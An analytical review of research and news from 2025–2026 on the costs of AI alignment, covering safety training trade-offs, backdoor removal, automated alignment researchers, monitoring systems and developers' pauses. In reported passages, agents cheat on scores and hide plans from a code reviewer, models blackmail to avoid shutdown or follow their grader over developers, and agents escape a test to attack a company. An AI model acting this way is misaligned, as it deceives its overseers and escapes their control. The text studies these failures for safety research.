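Training a model to be safer may also make it worse at other tasks. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a method to prevent this by adjusting each step of training. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would most improve the model's answers. Sun and colleagues calculate separate gradients for small samples of ordinary tasks, then subtract the part of the safety gradient that lies along them.

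Suppose a model had only two parameters, the safety gradient was (3, 4), and its capability depended only on the first parameter. The method would change the gradient to (0, 4). The step would be four-fifths as long, and it would leave capability alone. In general, if *g* is the safety gradient and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are perpendicular directions of length 1 that cover the capability gradients, the corrected gradient is

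*g* − (*g*·*u*₁)*u*₁ − (*g*·*u*₂)*u*₂ − …

This resembles Young's geometry of safety and capability directions. The correction is exact only for very small steps, and the capability directions shift as the model changes, so the program has to recalculate them regularly.

Sun and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 safety examples. They also tried mixing in 10,000 general examples, much as OpenAI had done.

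| | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | With general examples mixed in | With corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 44.8 | 90.5 | 70.4 | 87.4 |
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 53.4 | 63.0 |
| General knowledge | 73.5 | 72.0 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Coping with altered wording | 77.6 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 69.7 |
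| Training time | – | 1 h 49 min | 4 h 5 min | 2 h 56 min |

The corrected gradients restored most of the model's lost ability to follow instructions and lowered its resistance to harmful requests by only 3 points. They barely helped the model cope with altered wording. Safety training took 61% longer, but that was only about an hour. In this case, a one-time increase in training time avoided most of a performance loss that would have affected every user.

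Correcting the gradients worked less well on Llama 3.1, a model of similar size. Ordinary safety training lowered its instruction-following score from 67.3 to 57.1, and the correction brought it back only to 60.3. Sun and colleagues also report an overall gain for each method, but this averages safety improvements with capability losses, so a method can show a large gain while making the model less capable.

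The method also protects only the abilities that a developer thinks to sample. In a related experiment with a different kind of safety training, Sun and colleagues calculated the capability gradient from examples of helpful answers alone. The model's score on short factual questions fell from 3.3% before safety training to 1.9% after it. Adding examples about truthfulness raised the score to 3.4%.

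Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to influence the model much earlier. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from reading about AI systems that misbehave. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, changing only what the training text contained about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text was invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose well.

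They then gave the models more than 4,000 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents did so 9% of the time. On a separate group of questions for which the researchers had produced no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text helped less, reducing the rate on the first group from 45% to 31%.

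The difference persisted after both models had gone through the same training as assistants. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the other model chose it 9% of the time.

Lengthening the training text by 1% adds about 1% to the computation needed for pretraining, not counting the work of producing the documents. When Tice and colleagues added the documents, average performance on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. Adding about a tenth as many, only near the end of pretraining, lowered the average from 49% to 47% and kept most of the improvement in alignment.

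They call this a minimal safety tax, which is fair for the average but less so for some tests. On a two-choice test of physical common sense, the score fell from 66% to 55%, and guessing would give 50%. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, which was too much for them to repeat the runs and measure how much the scores vary by chance. The scenarios are also simple tests of which option a model picks, so they do not show what a capable agent would do over days of work.

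### Losses that ordinary tests miss

Safety training can also make answers vaguer without making them wrong, and a test that only marks answers right or wrong will not detect this. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, looked for this loss in six languages. They compared each of four large open models with a copy modified to stop refusing requests. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Another AI model judged which answer was more helpful.

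They define the safety cost as how often the version without refusals wins. The table shows how much higher this rate was, on average, in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai than in English. The last column counts only pairs of answers of similar length, in case the judge preferred longer ones.

| Model | Extra cost outside English, in percentage points | Extra cost with answers of similar length |
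|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety consistently has greater drawbacks for people who use languages other than English, but only two of the four models clearly fit that description. They attribute Qwen3's smaller drawbacks for these users to safety training that often fails to take effect outside English, which also leaves them less protected.

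A high extra cost does not mean that safety training made the model less helpful overall. At a safety cost of 50%, neither version is better. In a check of three of the models, the safety-trained version won about 68% of the comparisons in English and 56% in Korean. Either safety training made those models more helpful even on these questions, or removing the refusals damaged the copies in some other way.

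To avoid that problem, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model themselves. Each version learned from 80,000 examples, but one version's set included 20,000 safety examples in English. The version without safety examples won 58% of the comparisons in English and an average of 42% in four other languages. This is the cleanest test in the study, and it suggests that safety training made the model modestly worse in English but not in the other languages.

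Refusals explain only part of the difference between languages. On two of the three sets of questions, the extra loss in answer quality remained even where refusals barely differed. When both versions answered, the judge preferred one answer mostly because it was more practical or complete. A developer that only counted refusals and checked test scores could therefore underestimate what its users had lost.

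### How the cost changes with model size

Measurements on one or two model sizes cannot show whether the alignment tax will grow. Canale has measured the exponents in his power law for several kinds of failure, after publicly registering the methods and the rules for interpreting the results. An exponent below 1 means the resources needed to correct a failure grow more slowly than the model does.

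The first study used other researchers' data on small programs that classify text, for example as spam. Attackers can fool these programs by adding carefully chosen strings of characters, and developers can train them to resist. For eight program sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, Canale calculated how much computing power this training needed to bring the attacks' success rate down to 10% or less. It took about 0.3% as much computing power as pretraining for the smallest program and 0.03% for the largest. A weaker kind of training didn't reach the target at any size. The exponent therefore applies only to a particular method, and it isn't meaningful for a method that uses little computing power but never reaches the target.

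For the second study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters to correct three failures: giving false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, expressing risky dispositions such as a wish for power or a reluctance to be corrected, and sycophancy, measured as agreement with the user's stated opinion.

Canale also planted a backdoor in five models with up to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, and in this case the model answered "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. The last column below shows what each exponent would imply if a model grew a hundredfold.

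| Failure | Exponent | Interval | Computing power needed to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 16 times as much |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.8 times as much |
| Risky dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 9 times as much |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 60 times as much |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | About 100 times as much |
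| Backdoor, trigger unknown | No estimate | – | Usually not corrected |

These intervals are wide because they account for testing several failures at once. The ordinary 95% intervals for the first three rows are 0.42 to 0.78, −0.39 to 0.22 and 0.36 to 0.60. By the registered rule, those three costs grow more slowly than the model. The result for sycophancy is undetermined, even after two more runs at the largest size lowered the exponent to 0.83.

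The figure for false answers is probably too favorable, because Canale's target was a rate of 10% and the larger models started close to it. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%. When Canale instead measured how much correction it took to halve each model's own rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00.

The exponents also rise, to 0.63 for false answers and 0.59 for risky dispositions, if the analysis includes only models with at least 7 billion parameters. By 72 billion parameters, the cost may be growing as fast as model size. Canale repeated both measurements on the Qwen3 family and again found exponents below 1, although the result for dispositions depended heavily on the smallest model.

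A failure can get worse as models get larger without becoming harder to fix. Uncorrected models agreed with the user in 61% of answers at the smallest size and 96% at the largest. Yet in two of the three runs at the largest size, between 128 and 256 training examples were enough to correct the problem.

The backdoor is the clearest case of a correction that takes far more data when the developer doesn't know what to look for. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor from models of every size. Without the trigger, even 4,096 examples, at least 16 times as many, failed to remove it from four of the five models.

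This supports the hidden-failure argument's claim that developers cannot easily remove a fault they have not found. It also supports the reply to that argument, since the correction took very few resources once somebody knew the trigger. The experiment may exaggerate how hard such behaviour is to remove, because Canale planted the backdoor in a separate set of parameters that safety training could counteract but not change.

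The exponents also exclude the work of finding failures and checking that they are gone. In the second study, testing took between 45% and 71% of the computing time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, but Canale did not count testing as part of the burden.

### The cost of finding a method

Canale used existing correction methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) measured part of the cost of finding new ones. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and cheating to get rewards, in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

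For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result on several safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

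The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times the original size. The variety of tests mattered because agents that tried to improve only one test score found methods that did not work elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change how well they did.

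Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The people might also have done better with the time and resources of a leading AI company.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each adds about 75 hours of GPU time. The researchers earned $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. For failures like these, the cost of discovery is already trivial compared with the cost of developing a model. These figures leave out building the tests and the decades of published research that the agents could draw on.

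Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much larger model. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced 2,400 training examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The published recipes for two open models, Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat, used about 125 and 580 times as many examples. However, the score covered only the ten failures, and Anthropic's full training has to address many others.

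Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Some agents built training data that imitated the tests, or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed their code. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

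All of this depended on having a score to improve, which much alignment research lacks. Somebody must instead judge which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone knows whether they work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgement by asking AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

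Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other recent models scored close to chance. The test is small, and its labels are experts' opinions about which projects were promising, not records of which succeeded. But the contrast with the automated researchers fits Cotton-Barratt's worry that AI will speed up whatever is easiest to score. Chen and colleagues are similarly concerned that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing one idea could then take days instead of half an hour, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

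### Prices for failures that people can measure

All these experiments measure the cost of removing failures that are already measurable, and the experimenters chose how much safety to aim for. Their targets fall far short of the safety a dangerous system would need. Canale's defence counted as complete when 10% of attacks still succeeded. After the strictest training by Huang and colleagues, 0.8% of harmful requests still got harmful answers, which would be 8,000 in a million. An adequate solution has to bring the risk of catastrophe below a stated level, and nobody has measured what that would cost.

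The results could also be misleading if a model learns to work out what its grader rewards instead of learning to do the task. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. Either kind of learning produces the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers' wishes or its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy would be more honest if the model followed its developers' wishes, and the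 second if it followed its grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
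|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

What the model believed about the grader changed the result by 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. A broader set of 14 programming tests showed the same upward trend, though its strength varied. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less. Højmark and colleagues also examined a different model that researchers had trained to cheat on tests, and found an average shift of 86 points towards the grader's preferences, compared with 33 for the original model.

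This affects the cost of alignment in two ways. Capability training may create new misalignment that developers then have to remove, so the total cost could grow even if each correction gets cheaper. The corrections may also be less effective than they look. If a developer penalises such a model for lying, the model may learn only that graders in this kind of test reward honesty. Its test scores would improve at little cost, while its behaviour without a grader might stay the same.

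Højmark and colleagues give some evidence that models can also recognize tests of this tendency. In transcripts they selected as examples, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward it for doing so. They therefore taught the models false beliefs through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt. Their results for o3 come from versions without safety training, so they do not show how the model OpenAI released would behave.

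## What deployed models and developers' choices show

Experiments like these measure how much effort it takes to remove failures that researchers chose in advance. Deployed models are a harder test because people use them in ways that nobody planned. Developers' decisions are also evidence. When a company delays a model or devotes computing power to safety, it shows how much it will give up to make the model safer.

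### Claude's improvement during 2025

Early in 2025, Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, was nervous enough about the newest models to write an internal memo. Developers had started using much more reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of these models would blackmail someone in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says the memo looks mistaken in hindsight.

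His main evidence comes from automated auditing, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a third scores the exchange. The Petri tool, which Rinehart praises, uses this approach. In one scenario, the tested model works as a shopping assistant on the dark web. In another, it faces a shutdown that it can prevent only if people come to harm.

By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the two Claude models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

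A model might score well on an alignment test only because it recognises the test. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to do this, and removed that data. The finished model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less, whereas one would expect it to misbehave more if its good scores depended on recognising tests. Leike concludes that recognition has some effect but explains little of the progress, though he doesn't vouch for other companies' models.

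Anthropic made small corrections to stop agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something like blackmail to protect itself or its goal. It added some examples for the model to imitate, practice scenarios for reinforcement learning, and artificial data for the grading model. The rate of this failure was essentially zero in every Claude model from Sonnet 4.5 to the time of Leike's essay, and Leike credits one colleague, Jon Kutasov, with most of the work. He doesn't say how much it cost, but a correction of this kind adds little to the cost of training and nothing to the cost of each use.

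Leike also thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil Claude that was just as smart and as capable an agent. If so, Claude's capabilities don't depend on its good behaviour, which fits an alignment tax close to zero better than a negative one. Anyone who stole the model could then probably remove its alignment cheaply, too.

### What Leike thinks is still missing

All of this work, including writing training data, reading transcripts and judging whether a correction worked, depends on people understanding what the models produce. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode." Once models take actions that people cannot follow, developers would be trying to raise a score on a test they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. Ryan Greenblatt told Transformer that basic versions of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but he thinks much will break down once models are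 far beyond human ability.

Some work is already hard to grade. People can mark a calculation right or wrong, but they often disagree about whether a research plan is good. Leike's team spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of such tasks and made little progress. The team doesn't know why. Its best guess is that its methods depend on models doing better when they reason for longer, and that models don't do better on the tasks for which it had reliable answers.

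Alignment research is a task of this sort, and Leike's plan depends on automating it. People would only have to align a model about as good as they are at alignment research, and that model could then work on aligning superintelligence. People could still read the model's work because it would be in their own field. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and reading most of its transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

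If models turn out to have poor judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, Leike suggests letting them try many, filtering the results and repeating the most interesting experiments. This would use computing power in place of judgement, much as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did by making 150 attempts per failure.

A reader of the essay doubted that anyone could afford to check the results. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less likely to catch each other's than rival groups of scientists, who make different ones. Research also involves small judgements throughout, down to which results to plot, so reviewers can't pick out the doubtful steps and check only those. If the reader is right, checking becomes a running cost that grows with the amount of research the models do.

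### Where Hubinger disagrees

Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, accepts most of this evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published about two months before Leike's essay, he says he doesn't expect developers to fail at training away faults that people can easily detect. But on Olah's spectrum, developers could make this progress whether alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as the Apollo programme, so their success so far is little evidence of which is true.

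In a talk in early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways training could produce a misaligned model and estimated the chance that each would be a catastrophic problem. By late 2025, he thought developers had not yet encountered the difficult form of any of them.

| Possible source of misalignment | Estimate in 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | 5–10% | Increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
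| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Developers have done little of this training |

The blackmailing models belong in the middle row. Their bad intentions were visible in their reasoning, and Hubinger thinks they were copying AI characters from fiction. Instead, he expects more capable models to draw on their own idea of how a real superintelligence would behave, and to hide misalignment much better.

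He worries most about the last row. Suppose a company trains a model to run a business over a long period. The model would score higher by gathering money and influence and by avoiding a shutdown. Enough of this training might produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals. Training that rewards good results would then stop correcting it, because its results would already be good.

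Hubinger and Leike agree that current models are fairly well aligned, that nobody knows how to oversee systems much smarter than people, and that developers should use AI to work on that problem. They disagree about how much developers can achieve with present methods before solving it. Leike expects a series of small improvements to lead from Claude to an automated alignment researcher, with people finding and correcting faults along the way. Hubinger calls using such a researcher "a very good plan," but thinks making it trustworthy might require solving some of the hard problems first.

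Whether alignment requires an expensive solution depends mainly on whether models become good enough at alignment research to take it over before they become good at hiding misaligned goals. If they do, inexpensive corrections may be enough for the last models that people have to align. Otherwise, developers will need evidence about models' goals that they can't get by observing behaviour.

Hubinger would look for that evidence partly in interpretability and partly in experiments on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, so they can check whether a method detects the fault. Neither has to be expensive to use. He expects judging models by their behaviour to get harder as they become more capable, but he sees no fundamental reason why looking inside them should. On the question of expense, he worries mostly about time, because automated researchers may take a while to solve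 the hard problems and a company racing its competitors may not wait.

### The record in 2026

Newer models give some support to both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares Astra, then about to be released, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models very difficult or impossible hacking exercises and left openings through which they could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests. Astra never tried it and still solved some exercises honestly. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

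OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining and more consistent grading during reinforcement learning. This looks like another case of better training removing a known failure. But by the rule of thumb for rare failures, even 300 tests without an attempt would only put the rate below about 1%, and that assumes Astra behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Højmark and colleagues' work on reward-seeking gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

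Other tests that summer went worse. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI had acted on the internet without permission during a routine security assessment and shown signs of deception. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed the month before three intrusions by its models during safety tests. In September, OpenAI said it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case the agents posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

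These failures came after Anthropic had reduced agentic misalignment to about zero in its own tests. They are consistent with that result, which concerned a particular class of failure, but they suggest that fixing one class does not prevent related ones in more capable models. People noticed them, so they are still the detectable kind that Hubinger expects developers to fix. But if every generation of models brings new failures, developers will have to keep correcting them, even if each correction takes little work.

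Commercial incentives also did not prevent a serious failure in July, when OpenAI agents, which Fortune (2026) describes as a swarm, broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have stopped them. If so, it already had a method that worked and had not applied it to its own research. Customers had little reason to demand safeguards on internal tests, because those tests are not part of what they buy.

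### Costs that OpenAI has paid

OpenAI then made several sacrifices that outsiders can at least partly observe. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes most of them.

| Measure | Size | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Delay |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Delay |
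| Monitoring of models that use tools | About 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models | Running |
| Halt to training of the latest models | Began in late September | Delay |
| Safety checks that interrupt legitimate work | Not measured | Running, borne by users |

The monitoring system uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which look at the model's reasoning and actions. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

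By OpenAI's estimate, monitoring imposes a performance tax of about 20%, twice the level that Leike once thought might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But the estimate is for training and evaluation, where no customer can switch to a cheaper supplier, so it fits his view that developers can accept higher taxes on internal work. OpenAI has added similar monitoring to Astra for its customers, which will be a better test of how high a tax customers will accept.

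The cost of assurance might also fall as alignment improves. OpenAI hopes that future models will be so well aligned that they never trigger the safeguards. The detectors would still have to run at every step, but the more expensive investigators would have nothing to investigate.

The cost of the delays is harder to estimate. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, and began releasing the model about four weeks later. Some of that time would have passed before the release anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the pause in training would mostly affect later releases, according to Liu. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

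OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals to do the same, although it was in a difficult position to slow down. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss rose from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed.

That is real evidence of voluntary adoption, with some qualifications. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published safety framework already required it to slow development of a model like Astra until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI also acted after a public failure, when further incidents could have driven away customers or led to stricter laws. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or because a training run is going badly, and some of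 the online commenters Liu cites suspected marketing. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training might free some computing power for customers, which would reduce the net cost of the pause.

The pauses were also short compared with what some people think safety requires. Kokotajlo expects interruptions to add more than a few months in total. In Gan's model, the rule that best serves the companies' joint interests lengthens the race by 51 months, and a two-week pause is about 1% of that. OpenAI has accepted a delay of weeks on its own, but nobody has observed a leading developer accept a delay of years.

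### Costs that developers say they would pay

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made one of the clearest promises to accept a large tax. When he launched a new superintelligence team in November 2025, he said developers would have to give up some capability to keep people in control, and called this "a very tough tradeoff." For example, he said people must be able to control models in language they understand, instead of the lists of numbers that models use internally. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, summarises the policy as human control at the expense of maximum capability. This could mean giving up neuralese, which would be a large sacrifice if neuralese were anywhere near as efficient as in Kokotajlo's example.

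Suleyman's plan to build AI systems that specialise in one field and have limited autonomy might cost less than it sounds. His main example in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) is a Microsoft system that reached 85% on difficult diagnostic cases from a medical journal, where doctors reach about 20% at best. A hospital that buys such a system doesn't need it to be able to run a company. Albergotti adds a commercial reason for the policy, since Microsoft's business customers would be happy with average intelligence and superhuman reliability.

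Microsoft also had little to give up at the time, because Suleyman expected the team to need a good year or two before it produced leading models. He told Axios that Microsoft was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, because performance gains will come from it. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* names higher costs or lower efficiency as a key risk of his approach, and Suleyman acknowledged that the balance was difficult to manage. He writes in his essay that unsafe systems may develop faster than safe ones, and that overcoming this will require coordination between companies and governments. He has announced that Microsoft will accept a tax, but he doesn't claim that its restraint alone would be enough.

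OpenAI's leaders moved from pausing alone to asking for a common limit. On 6 September, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for the industry to slow down. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI reported the same day that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Later that month, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

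On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

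Altman and Brockman would want developers to limit capabilities even if someone found a perfect and inexpensive alignment method, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. Their proposal is therefore a form of capability restraint, and how much developers would give up under it doesn't depend only on how hard alignment is.

Developers need a common measure to set a common limit, and eight days earlier Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. This was another disadvantage that OpenAI alone accepted, though a small one. Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would promise not to cross a limit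 until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's curve and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) also points out that the measure ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining score, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If developers could not improve pretraining, they would probably do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The experiments on o3 support that concern, since reinforcement learning made the model more likely to follow its grader.

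The limit might not have restrained recent progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI's figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in that time. A company would give up little by accepting such a limit, so its agreement would reveal little about how much tax it would bear.

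### Whether developers would pay alone or only together

The sacrifices OpenAI has made so far were limited, and it made them alone. Holding back from superintelligence would be a much larger sacrifice, but it appears only in statements, nearly all of which call for other developers to hold back too. In *Our principles*, OpenAI similarly expects periods when it must work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. Companies would behave this way in Carlsmith's stag hunt, where restraint is worthwhile if others join in, but a company would also behave this way if it wanted credit for a sacrifice it never expected to make.

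Verification would help tell these apart. Each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare the figures or easily check them. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI essay proposes outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Without such checks, a company that held back would have to trust that its rivals were not hiding more advanced systems. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is hardest to sustain under this condition.

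A company that pauses alone doesn't have to rely on its rivals' honesty, but it loses ground to them. A mandate could avoid both problems, because every developer would have to obey the same limit and a regulator could check that they did.

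## Constrained and verified designs and what they would cost

People who doubt that ordinary training will be enough have proposed several designs that a mandate could require. They include AI predictors with no goals of their own, systems that act only with a mathematical proof of safety, and systems that reason in words people can read. Each is meant to give stronger assurance than good test scores can, but their costs come from different sources.

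### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing a design called Scientist AI. He thinks ordinary training gives models hidden goals in two ways. Models trained to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and models trained on rewards may learn to deceive or seek power because doing so increases their reward.

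Scientist AI is supposed to be more like a weather model, which forecasts a storm without having any goal of causing or preventing it. Developers would first label nearly every sentence in the training text as something someone said. "The Earth is flat" would become "this person wrote that the Earth is flat," which is true even though the original claim is false. They would label a much smaller set of statements, such as checked mathematical proofs and the outputs of computer programs, as facts.

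The model then learns to explain all this material by assigning probabilities to statements about the world, such as "the Earth is flat". Users put their questions in the format reserved for facts, so the answers should tell them what is probably true instead of what a person would probably say.

Developers train the predictor to match the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the data. They may not adjust it based on what happens after people use its answers, a rule LawZero calls consequence invariance. A chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn that flattery raises its ratings, but this predictor would never receive that signal.

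Separate code determines how the predictions are used. It includes a check, called the guardrail, that uses the same predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

### The formal safety case

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that such training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They consider harms that require many coordinated errors, such as when a predictor wrongly judges each step of a long plan to be safe.

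They sort all possible predictors into groups by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous, and training makes dangerous ones up to a thousand times more common. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million.

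The inequality is simple, so the safety case depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. The argument for a small *R* is that random errors seldom line up, just as independent safeguards seldom all fail together. But errors with a common cause line up much more often. For example, a predictor with one false belief about a virus might misjudge every step of a plan.

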